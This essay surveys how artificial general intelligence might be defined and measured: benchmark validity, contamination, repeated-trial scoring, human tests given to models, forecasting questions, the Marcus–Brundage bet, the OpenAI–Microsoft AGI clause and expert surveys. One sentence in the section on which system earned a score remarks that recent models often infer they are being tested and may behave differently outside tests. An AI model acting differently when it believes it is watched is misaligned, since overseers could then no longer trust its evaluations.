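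Physical work matters to the economic criterion because people are paid for so much of it. Morris and colleagues left physical tasks out of *Levels of AGI*, but OpenAI's charter doesn't exclude them. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) uses the narrower standard of an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He considers Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by that standard, but acknowledges that the standard excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

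### When jobs and generality come apart

Machines could do most paid work without any of them being generally intelligent. Suppose one system drives lorries, another folds towels, a third reads X-rays, and so on for thousands of occupations. Together they might satisfy the charter, which uses the plural "systems", although each would be as narrow as a chess program. They would transform the economy, but somebody would have to build another machine whenever a new kind of job appeared. Nilsson wanted to avoid this outcome and argued for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any job. A criterion for AGI would need to require explicitly that one system do the jobs and be able to learn others.

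Conversely, hardly anyone might employ a generally intelligent system, perhaps because it costs too much. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, observe that many tasks are already not worth the price of Fable 5.2. For this reason they left government and real estate out of their benchmark and concentrated on fields such as chip design and finance, where they expect the strongest models to matter most. The law may also keep a system out of work, for example by requiring a licensed doctor to sign every prescription. Neither obstacle makes the system less able, so the share of jobs that AI has taken is a poor measure of generality. A tester should ask what a system could do if someone gave it the job.

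An economic criterion, however, must account for cost. The Remote Labor Index includes a measure called autoflation, the percentage by which the total cost of its projects falls when a buyer always picks the cheapest acceptable option. If an agent completes a $200 project for $20, the buyer saves $180. If the agent's computing costs $300, the project adds nothing to autoflation, though the agent's success still counts towards the automation rate.

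The set of paid jobs also changes as machines take them over. Two centuries ago, most people worked in farming. Tractors and combine harvesters now do much of that work better than people did, but nobody considers them intelligent. People moved into other jobs, many of them new. If "most economically valuable work" means the work people do at the time of the test, machines may never reach the threshold, because whatever they do cheaply stops being a human job and loses much of its market value. Epoch's missing chart task is a small example.

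A tester could avoid this by fixing the list of jobs on a certain date, as the Remote Labor Index does with its 240 projects. Progress would then be measurable, but developers could prepare for the listed jobs, and the list would slowly go out of date. Adding newly created jobs every year would make the test harder to prepare for. It would also measure how quickly one system can learn work that did not exist when it was trained, which a test of only old jobs cannot do.

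## When a test score is good evidence

Every criterion so far uses a limited test to support a claim about what a system could do outside that test. An agent that completes a set of freelance projects, for instance, is interesting because it could presumably complete others. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A spelling test may be accurate and fair, but it has low construct validity if a school uses it to find the best novelists.

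### What a high score has to rule out

A high score shows general ability only if no narrower system could have produced it. In practice, the score is stronger evidence when a narrow system is less likely to achieve it. Suppose a tester thinks a system is equally likely to be general or narrow, and that a general system has a 90% chance of scoring above 95 on some test. If a narrow system trained for the test has a 60% chance of doing the same, such a score raises the probability that the system is general from 50% to only 60%. If a narrow system has a 5% chance, the same score raises that probability to about 95%.

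Benchmark designers often do little to rule out alternative explanations for a score. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts examine the 445 papers that introduced a language model benchmark, out of 46,114 papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the 445 defined what they were measuring, but the experts considered nearly half of the definitions contested. Only 53% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review does not cover benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

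A test's validity also depends on what its score is used to claim. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, a generally valid test of school maths. They are more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning, because a model also needs reading comprehension and arithmetic to solve the problems. Similarly, Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, which are only part of human intelligence. He doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI.

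### Contamination and targeted training

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. Researchers can check for this by writing new questions of the same kind. Models did significantly worse on new problems resembling GSM8K, and Bean and colleagues take this as a likely sign of contamination.

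Targeted training is harder to detect, because the model has practised the type of problem without seeing the question. ARC Prize (2025) found evidence of it when testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on its grid puzzles. The model received the grids as arrays of digits, and the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Yet its reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct colours for those digits in ARC puzzles. ARC Prize concluded that the training data probably contained a lot of ARC material. The colours do not prove that the model had seen any hidden puzzle, since the public puzzles use the same colour code.

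A hidden test set stops a model from memorising the answers, as long as the questions stay secret. But a developer can still train the model on thousands of similar puzzles, which can raise its score a great deal if the hidden and public sets are alike. ARC Prize still sees some real progress in such results, because reasoning models can handle puzzles further from their training data than earlier models could.

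Developers can also overfit a hidden test set by using it too often. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a system on 100 hidden questions, and each version has an even chance of answering each question correctly. The best version will score about 59% on average, though all 20 are equally good. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford call rerunning a test under different conditions until the number improves "benchmaxxing", according to The Next Web. They were commenting on OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, where Fortune found that five figures had changed after publication. Astra's reported hallucination rate, for example, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the setup.

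For some purposes, a test score is still good evidence after targeted training. An accountant who buys a model for its high score on tax returns gets a model that does them well, even if it was trained on millions of them. The training only makes the score weaker evidence that the model can do tasks it wasn't trained to do.

### Peak and reliable performance

Asking each question once shows how often a system is right, but not whether it would be right again or could handle a slightly different version. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured both in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that require the same skill. Eighteen models answered every question six times without tools.

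The strict score for a family is the probability that four tries at each of its four questions, 16 in all, would be correct. If a model got *c* of its six answers to a question right, the probability that four answers drawn at random are all right is

C(*c*,4) ÷ C(6,4)

where C(*c*,4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from *c*. Six right answers give 1, five give 5/15 or 1/3, four give 1/15, and fewer give 0. The family's score is the product for its four questions. A model that makes one mistake in 24 answers is therefore right 96% of the time, but its strict score for the family is only 33%.

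The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right but averaged 86% on the strict score. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest strict score, 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 models fell from 69% to 19%. Some of the drop comes from requiring all 16 tries to be right. If mistakes were spread at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would meet that requirement in only 61% of families. The best models did better than that because their mistakes were concentrated in certain questions.

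Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers. More reasoning hardly helped with misread images, although it helped a lot with text. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle without noticing a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. Familiarity with a problem can therefore lower a score as well as raise it.

The results do not measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. The results also do not show that models are less reliable than people. Four people tried each original question once and got 91% right, which was lower than the best models' scores, even though the team had already dropped every question that more than one of the four missed. Nobody tested people on the variants or on repeated tries, so the 86% has no human equivalent.

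### Human tests given to machines

A law graduate who passes the bar exam can almost certainly count the chairs in a room, so the exam doesn't need to test counting. We can't assume the same of a model that passes. When Kelly and colleagues ranked types of question by difficulty, the types that were harder for people tended to be easier for models, with a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and found it easy to count objects, which was among the types models did worst on.

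This is a problem for anyone who gives machines tests designed for people, as *A Definition of AGI* does with its cognitive batteries. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner et al., 2025) compares the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where it may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. Psychologists choose test questions and interpret scores based on how a sample of people answered, so we cannot assume that the same interpretation holds for machines.

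The property that has to carry over is measurement invariance. If two test-takers have the same underlying ability, they should have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. Psychologists often describe the score on a question as

score = *a* + *b* × ability + noise

where *b* is how strongly the question reflects the ability. If *b* is large for people but close to zero for models, perhaps because models remember the answer, equal scores do not indicate equal ability. Researchers can check this by giving many people and many models the same questions and estimating *a* and *b* for each group.

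Personality questionnaires have failed such checks. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises an experiment in which three language models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Their answers also lacked the pattern that lets psychologists sort people's answers into five traits. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) concludes that tests of sexism, racism and morality, in their original form, may not suit language models.

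Tests of ability provide stronger evidence about a model than questionnaires do, because a correct solution is correct whoever produces it. A model that passes a maths exam can evidently do that kind of maths. We need further evidence to conclude that it can also do whatever a person with the same mark could do.

### Whether one general factor runs through AI scores

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in their scores. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found an even stronger factor in AI scores. Newer analyses include *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

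| Analysis | AI models | Tests | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90%, or 77% after removing the general improvement over time |
| Epoch AI | – | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About half |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because a factor looks stronger when the tests resemble one another. Ilić and Gignac did not test spatial ability, memory span or speed, and left open whether their factor reflects intelligence or only acquired knowledge. The factor may also be changing. In Krakauer's data, it explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when reasoning models appeared. The groups contained eight and four models,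 so the decline is only suggestive.

A general factor describes differences between systems, not how able they are, so it can exist among weak models as easily as among strong ones. It also cannot reveal an ability that every model lacks, because if they all score zero on a test, the scores have no variation to correlate with other tests.

Such a factor can also have two different causes, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability improves performance on every task, so a few high scores are good evidence of ability at untested tasks. In the contingent case, developers train separately for maths, law, programming and so on. The best-funded developers do well at all of them, so the scores correlate even if none of the skills helps with the others. A high average is then weak evidence of ability at a task that nobody has trained for.

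Correlations alone cannot distinguish these cases, but Epoch AI found what it considers slight evidence for the contingent explanation. After the general factor, the next pattern in its data separated Anthropic's Claude models from others. The Claude models of the time were relatively good at acting as agents and relatively weak at vision and advanced maths. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, and the benefit apparently did not spread to everything else.

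Even with a strong general factor, a benchmark average is a poor guide to which model is best. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks and found a general factor closely tied to model size. They then ranked the models by this factor, adjusting for who had submitted each model and how it was trained. Only one model from the top 1% of the original leaderboard was still in the top 1%, although about 90% remained in the top tenth.

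### Which system earned the score

A test score is evidence about everything that helped to produce it, including the software around the model. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses, and it scored 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other. Other software can make a comparable difference. A program by Poetiq that has a model repeatedly check and revise its answers raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, and raised the cost per task from $0.81 to about $31.

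A developer can go further and run a team of agents. Copies of one model that vote on the answer can correct occasional slips, but not mistakes that every copy makes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, roughly half of the shortfall in the strict scores came from questions that a model got wrong in all six tries. Mixing different models does not always help either, since 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant of one spatial puzzle.

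Adding up the achievements of a company's separate models is harder to justify. Suppose three models each solve a different 30% of a set of tasks. Together they solve 90%, but only if something sends each task to the right model. If a program does this, a tester can treat the program and the models as one system, but if a person does it, part of the ability belongs to the person.

Any of these arrangements might qualify as generally intelligent, since people also rely on notebooks and colleagues. But a test score supports a claim only about the system that was tested. Otherwise a company could advertise the score of an expensive team of agents alongside the price and speed of a single model. Even the tested system may behave differently outside the test, because recent models often infer that they are probably being tested.

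### Safeguards

Before treating a score as evidence of general ability, a careful tester would:

1. State in advance what the test measures, what it leaves out and which result would count against the claim. Sühr and colleagues explain why the last part matters. A model that gives the same answer to every item on a personality questionnaire can land near the human average, because many items are worded in opposite directions and cancel out.
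2. Fix the model version, harness, tools, number of agents and budget before the test, and publish every run. Vincent Sunn Chen of the company Snorkel AI suggests that companies should also explain what changed whenever they revise a published score.
3. Write new tasks and keep most of them secret, as Kelly and colleagues did with 432 of their 544 questions. Some of the secret tasks should differ in form from the public ones, so that practice on the public set is less useful.
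4. Repeat and vary every task, and give people the same repeats and variants.
5. Test incidental skills separately. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a special format, so a model may fail because of the format.
6. Report the uncertainty. GPT-6.2 Astra's strict score of 92.4% has a margin of about 4 points either way, and GPT-6.2 Sol's 86.9% has a margin of about 5. The ranges overlap, so Astra's lead could be partly luck.
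7. Check whether the score predicts performance on something unusual that the developer did not prepare for. Epoch AI proposes such a check but points out that outsiders do not know what a model saw in training. The developer would have to disclose the training data or let an independent party search it.

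## Attempts to fix a standard in advance

Anyone who writes down the conditions for AGI before a system can meet them gives up the chance to adjust them after seeing the results. Kurzweil and Kapor did this for the Turing test with their 2002 bet. Others have tried it for general intelligence, or part of it, usually for a practical reason. Researchers wanted a common goal, and forecasters needed a yes-or-no question. OpenAI and Microsoft had tied a lot of money to the arrival of AGI, and EU legislators had to decide which models to regulate.

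### The 2009 roadmap

In October 2009, AGI researchers met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to work out how to measure progress in their field. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel et al., 2012) presented the result. Its twelve co-authors, who included Ben Goertzel and Joscha Bach, knew that their field had no agreed definition of general intelligence, and they thought human abilities were too varied for a detailed scoring system. But they agreed on a goal, Nils Nilsson's general-purpose machine that people could teach to do any job.

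Between a newborn's abilities and that destination they placed seven scenarios, counting the robot and virtual versions of preschool separately.

| Scenario | What the system has to do |
|---|---|
| Video games | Learn many games from picture, sound and controller alone, including games its developers have never seen |
| Preschool (robot or virtual) | Play and talk as a young child does, and take versions of the tests psychologists give to children |
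| Reading | Work through the grade-school reading curriculum and pass the children's assessments |
| Stories and scenes | Retell a story in another form, such as a film sequence, or put a film into words |
| High school | Attend a real class as an avatar on a big screen, learn from the textbook and get on with classmates |
| Coffee | Pass Wozniak's coffee test, which here includes explaining itself at the door, making the coffee to the householder's taste and serving it in another room |

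Adams and colleagues also proposed a rough measure of progress based on a list of abilities such as memory, reasoning and social interaction. If a system did well on tasks covering 25% of these abilities, in several scenarios, its makers could claim interesting progress. At 50% they could claim very substantial progress, and at 90% they could claim to be close to general intelligence.

They chose not to propose a contest, because its organisers would have to decide which tasks come first, and that would put off researchers whose methods start elsewhere. They also worried that a developer could handle any long list of tasks by writing a separate narrow program for each one and adding a switch that picks the right program. To discourage this, they recommended broad families of tasks in settings not fixed beforehand, such as an arbitrary preschool instead of a particular one.

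The next step was to turn the scenarios into detailed, scored tasks, but no generally accepted test resulted. By about 2020, programs had made impressive progress on video games, reading and grade-school questions, which make up more than half of the roadmap, but it was debatable how much of this was progress towards general intelligence. The video-game scenario closely resembles ARC-AGI-3, on which the best models now do very well, but Adams and colleagues wanted the games to range up to three-dimensional ones such as *Half-Life*.

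### Beyond the Turing Test

Gary Marcus, Francesca Rossi and Manuela Veloso organised a workshop called Beyond the Turing Test in Austin, Texas, in January 2015, a few months after the University of Reading announced that Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. They wanted to replace Turing's single test with a regular championship of several events, like a decathlon.

*AI Magazine* published many of the proposals in 2016. Peter Clark and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI suggested school science exams. Charles Ortiz suggested having robots build things from instructions, as people do with flat-pack furniture. Sam Adams, lead author on the 2009 roadmap, proposed an "I-athlon" with two IBM colleagues. Marcus favoured having a program watch a video and answer questions about it, an idea he later included in his bet with Brundage.

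The full championship never took place, but some of the events did. In the Allen Institute's science contest, which ended in 2016, the winning program answered about 59% of eighth-grade multiple-choice questions correctly. Three years later, the institute's Aristo program scored more than 90% on the multiple-choice part of a New York eighth-grade science exam, excluding questions with diagrams. The result was weak evidence of general intelligence, because Aristo was a system for answering science questions and could not have entered Ortiz's event.

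### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Another of the planned events already had exact rules. The computer scientist Hector Levesque had proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test, and developed it with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. It takes its name from Terry Winograd, who had published an example of this kind of question in 1972. The best-known one reads:

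- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too *big*. What is too big?
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too *small*. What is too small?

The Winograd Schema Challenge asks what "it" refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't help, so a reader apparently has to know something about putting objects into containers. Levesque and his co-authors required questions that people find easy and that a program could not answer by looking up which words often occur together. Unlike a Turing test, the challenge needs no judge and doesn't reward deception.

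The organisers held a contest at a conference in New York in 2016, with a $25,000 prize from the speech-technology company Nuance. Entrants needed 90% to get through the first round, but the best program scored 58%, not far above guessing.

Language models then beat the challenge within three years. A model can replace "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and compare the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. In 2019, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues at the Allen Institute and the University of Washington collected about 44,000 similar questions, called WinoGrande, and filtered out many that contained accidental clues. A model trained on them got 90% on Levesque's original set of 273 questions. On WinoGrande, the best model scored 79%, compared with 94% for people, which suggests that the original questions had been easier for machines than intended.

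*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, which Davis and Morgenstern wrote with Marcus and two others, accepts that programs had beaten the test but denies that this had solved the problem of common sense. People may need common sense to answer a question that a machine can answer in some other way. Davis and Morgenstern had fixed the threshold in advance and a system had reached it, but reaching it no longer supported the claim they had built the test to support.

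### Two Metaculus questions

The challenge lived on as one of the conditions in a forecasting question. Metaculus is a website where people estimate the probability or date of future events, and each question needs conditions clear enough for someone to settle it. Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) requires one unified system to do four things:

| Condition | Best evidence | Remaining doubt |
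|---|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute test when given a persona | The contest no longer exists, so somebody has to decide what is equivalent |
| Score 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as WinoGrande | Models trained for WinoGrande have passed 90% | They were specialised systems |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT maths exam, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800, around the 89th percentile | Developers rarely disclose what was in the training data |
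| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | None accepted as of February 2026 | – |

In February 2026, Ethan Mollick counted three of the four conditions as met, by GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4 respectively, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). That count is generous, because GPT-3 scored about 78% on WinoGrande and so met the second condition at best on the easier original questions. The count also combines three systems, whereas a single system must meet all four conditions. None is known to have done so by early December 2026. Today's best models probably could if someone tested them properly, but developers have little commercial reason to test a model on an old Atari game, and they would have to search its training data for SAT exams.

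A harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, also requires a single unified system. Its conditions, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies for a prediction market, are to:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine
- assemble a complicated model car, a 1:8 scale Ferrari, from human-readable instructions, using suitable robot hardware
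- average at least 90% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, with at least 75% in every subject
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS on the first attempt

Leading models exceeded an average of 90% on MMLU in 2024. The requirement of 75% in every subject is harder to apply, because a 2024 review found errors in more than half of the virology questions it checked, and a model could fail by giving correct answers that are marked wrong. Developers now mostly use newer programming benchmarks than APPS, so the APPS requirement is hard to check from published results. No published Turing test of a 2026 model meets the conversation requirement, and no robot is known to have built the car.

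The Metaculus forecast for this question has hardly changed overall, although models have improved enormously. In February 2025, the median date was 4 April 2030, and forecasters gave a 50% chance that the date would fall between October 2026 and April 2038. By October 2025 the median had moved to June 2033, but in November 2026 it was 15 April 2030. For the easier question, the median in October 2025 was 17 October 2027.

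These dates are forecasts of when someone will announce a system that meets these particular conditions, although they are often quoted as forecasts of AGI. A system that did all office work but could not control a robot would change the economy but would not meet the conditions of the harder question. Some of the remaining delay may therefore reflect doubts about robots, or about whether anyone will run the tests.

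### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage left robots out of their bet, partly because they did not want it to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed the terms on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027:

1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
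2. Read a new novel and answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without obvious hallucinations.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who is not an expert.
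7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays.
9. Make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries of Nobel calibre.
10. Translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Tasks 7 to 9 must involve little or no human help. If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice, and if Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At these odds, an ordinary gambler in Brundage's position would need a chance of winning above about 91% to expect a profit. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* at first gave him a much lower chance, 17% in January 2025, when there were 54 forecasters.

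A panel that both men accept will decide, and it will have wide discretion and can take months if necessary. A task counts as achieved if an AI could feasibly do it at modest cost, even if nobody has tried, with $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work as a guide. Developers may not use ten completely separate systems for the ten tasks, but they may do some tailoring, since people also have to study screenplays before they write a good one.

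The two men later made the mathematical task more precise. The system would have to translate the proofs in 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, all 20 correctly. The papers could rely only on results that a computer library contains or that can be traced back to one with limited extra reading. Nobody has written a comparable definition of "Pulitzer-calibre", so the panel will have to rely on taste.

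As of early December 2026, neither side appears to have published a task-by-task score. *2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's forecast that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. When Huang declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, Marcus referred him to the ten tasks, according to the AGI Society.

Some evidence from 2026 favours Brundage. The ARC-AGI-3 results are relevant to the task of learning new games, and GPT-6 Astra's formal version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the mathematical task. However, Astra formalised one proof that OpenAI chose, while the task requires formalising 20 papers that somebody else chooses. The Navier–Stokes result itself might persuade a panel that AI can make discoveries of Nobel calibre, although a different model found it.

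The bet is also stricter than most criteria for AGI. Marcus and Brundage say four of the tasks push the limits of the most proficient humans. A system can fail only two tasks, so it must succeed at two or more of those four, and hardly any person could do that and also write good legal briefs and bug-free code. They agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, but they do not say that seven would be evidence against it, so a win for Marcus would not settle whether the system is generally intelligent.

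### The clause in the OpenAI–Microsoft agreement

A vague condition mattered more in the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft than in a bet for charity, because it could have determined who controlled some of the most valuable technology in the world. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to the company. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from that announcement onward. OpenAI's charter defined AGI but gave no test for it. VentureBeat reported that the six members of OpenAI's non-profit board were to decide when the company had attained AGI. Microsoft's licence would not cover the system they judged to have reached it.

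This gave the decision to one of the two parties with a financial interest in it. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025). According to Wall Street Journal reporting that Futurism summarised, some Microsoft executives had considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable" from the start, and OpenAI executives discussed declaring AGI on the basis of an AI coding agent.

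A 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial threshold. The Information wrote in December 2024 that, under the agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The report relied on documents OpenAI had given to investors, and neither company has mentioned the figure in its later public statements about the partnership. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* notes that OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

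The sum of money is a less exact threshold than it looks, because the condition concerned the *ability* to generate profits, which somebody would still have had to forecast. Profit is also a poor measure of generality, since a narrow system that designed one very successful drug might earn $100 billion.

In October 2025 the companies took the final decision away from OpenAI by agreeing that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI it made (Microsoft, 2025). In a joint statement that Microsoft published in February 2026, the companies confirmed that the definition and process had not changed, but they did not give the definition. The table shows how the consequences of a declaration changed, according to the published terms.

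| Period | Who would decide | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to October 2025 | OpenAI's board | The AGI system would fall outside Microsoft's licence |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI, subject to the expert panel | OpenAI's revenue payments and Microsoft's exclusive rights would end, as would its access to confidential research methods (by 2030 at the latest) |
| Since April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing; the terms run to fixed dates |

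The October 2025 agreement had already removed much of what was at stake by letting Microsoft use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that this licence would no longer be exclusive and that OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. OpenAI published the same terms.

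Microsoft's announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel, but Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both infer from its phrase about technology progress that the clause has gone. Brockman supported their reading in September, when a reporter asked whether "Welcome to the AGI era" was a formal declaration. According to Huxiu, he replied that the term AGI was no longer tied to the agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission-level or spiritual concept. Welcoming the AGI era a few months earlier might have started a formal review by the panel. There is no public sign that the panel ever assessed a system.

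### The EU's definition of a general-purpose model

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets the only standard in this group with legal force, though it does not concern AGI. The Act places duties on companies that offer "general-purpose AI models", such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. Under Article 3, a model qualifies if it "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other products. Models that a company uses only for research before release are exempt.

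A company can't tell from the phrase "significant generality" whether the law applies to it. The European Commission therefore issued guidelines in July 2025 with an indicative threshold. A model presumably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, however much computing went into it, because its range of tasks is too narrow.

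This standard requires breadth but hardly any particular level of ability. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, so it would pass the Commission's threshold, but it would count as Emerging AGI at most on Google DeepMind's grid. The Act adds a category of "systemic risk" for the strongest models, and presumes that a model belongs in it if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. These thresholds measure the computing used to train a model rather than its abilities, and better training methods will let developers build equally capable models with less computing. The Commission accepted that weakness in exchange for a number that a company can calculate before training ends.

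### Lists, single systems and judges

On most of these lists, different systems have met different conditions. One program learned to resolve pronouns, another passed school science exams, and a third imitated a student in a chat. The lists' writers expected this. Adams and colleagues warned about narrow programs joined by a switch that selects among them, Metaculus requires a unified system, and Marcus and Brundage rule out ten separate systems.

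However, a single network can satisfy such a rule without being general. A developer could train one model on Winograd schemas, SAT problems and *Montezuma's Revenge* until it met the Metaculus conditions, and it would still count as one system even if the training had made it worse at everything else. Adams and colleagues advise leaving the exact setting open until the test. This addresses the problem better than requiring a single system does, because the developer doesn't know what to train for.

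If a standard is left open, somebody has to judge whether it has been met, and people have accepted a judge only when little was at stake. Marcus and Brundage can let a panel decide what counts as "Oscar-calibre" because the loser of their bet gives money to charity. OpenAI and Microsoft tried relying on a board, reportedly on a sum of money, and then on a panel, before they settled on calendar dates.

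## Why researchers still disagree

People can settle a bet or a contract about AGI without agreeing on what AGI is. Researchers have never agreed on what it is, even though they have far more evidence than they had a few years ago. Surveys give some idea of their opinions, but the answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

### What the surveys asked

The best-known figure comes from a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In it, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025). The question was about current methods rather than when AGI will arrive, so a researcher who expected some new method to produce AGI within two years could have given the same answer.

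The survey had 475 respondents, 67% of them mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students. Respondents could skip topics, and only 31% answered the questions on AI with a physical body, while slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning. The 76% may therefore be a share of far fewer than 475 people. According to van der Weij, 77% also prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

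Other surveys asked about dates, or about whether experts will ever agree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre, surveyed experts and analysts the same year. The most recent survey is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

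| Survey | Respondents | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | When will unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers? | 50% chance by 2047 |
| Imagining the Digital Future, 2023 | 231 experts and analysts | Will there be a scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI has been achieved? | 45% likely, 49% unlikely, 6% don't know |
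| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists | Will most of this panel agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, when? | 80% chance; if so, 2050 |

Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The median answer was 2116, which is 69 years after the median for the question about tasks (2047), even though occupations are made up of tasks and the two questions look almost equivalent. Opinions also shift quickly. In a similar survey a year earlier, the median for the question about tasks was 2060.

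Under the strict definition that the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel, a commercial system counts as AGI if it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel's 2050 forecast assumes that it will eventually agree such a system exists. Combining the two median forecasts gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the experts did not consider it more likely than not by then.

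The same experts may have underestimated the pace of progress. They expected the best 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

None of these surveys included a question on whether an existing system is AGI, so they do not show how many researchers agree with what Brockman and Huang said in September.

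### Skill, learning, labour or understanding

The simplest explanation for the disagreement is that researchers want to measure different things. They even define "reasoning" differently. When AAAI asked which properties a process needs to count as reasoning, 77.5% of respondents chose the ability to incorporate knowledge, but only 37.4% chose guaranteed correctness. A language model that is usually right might meet the first requirement but not the second.

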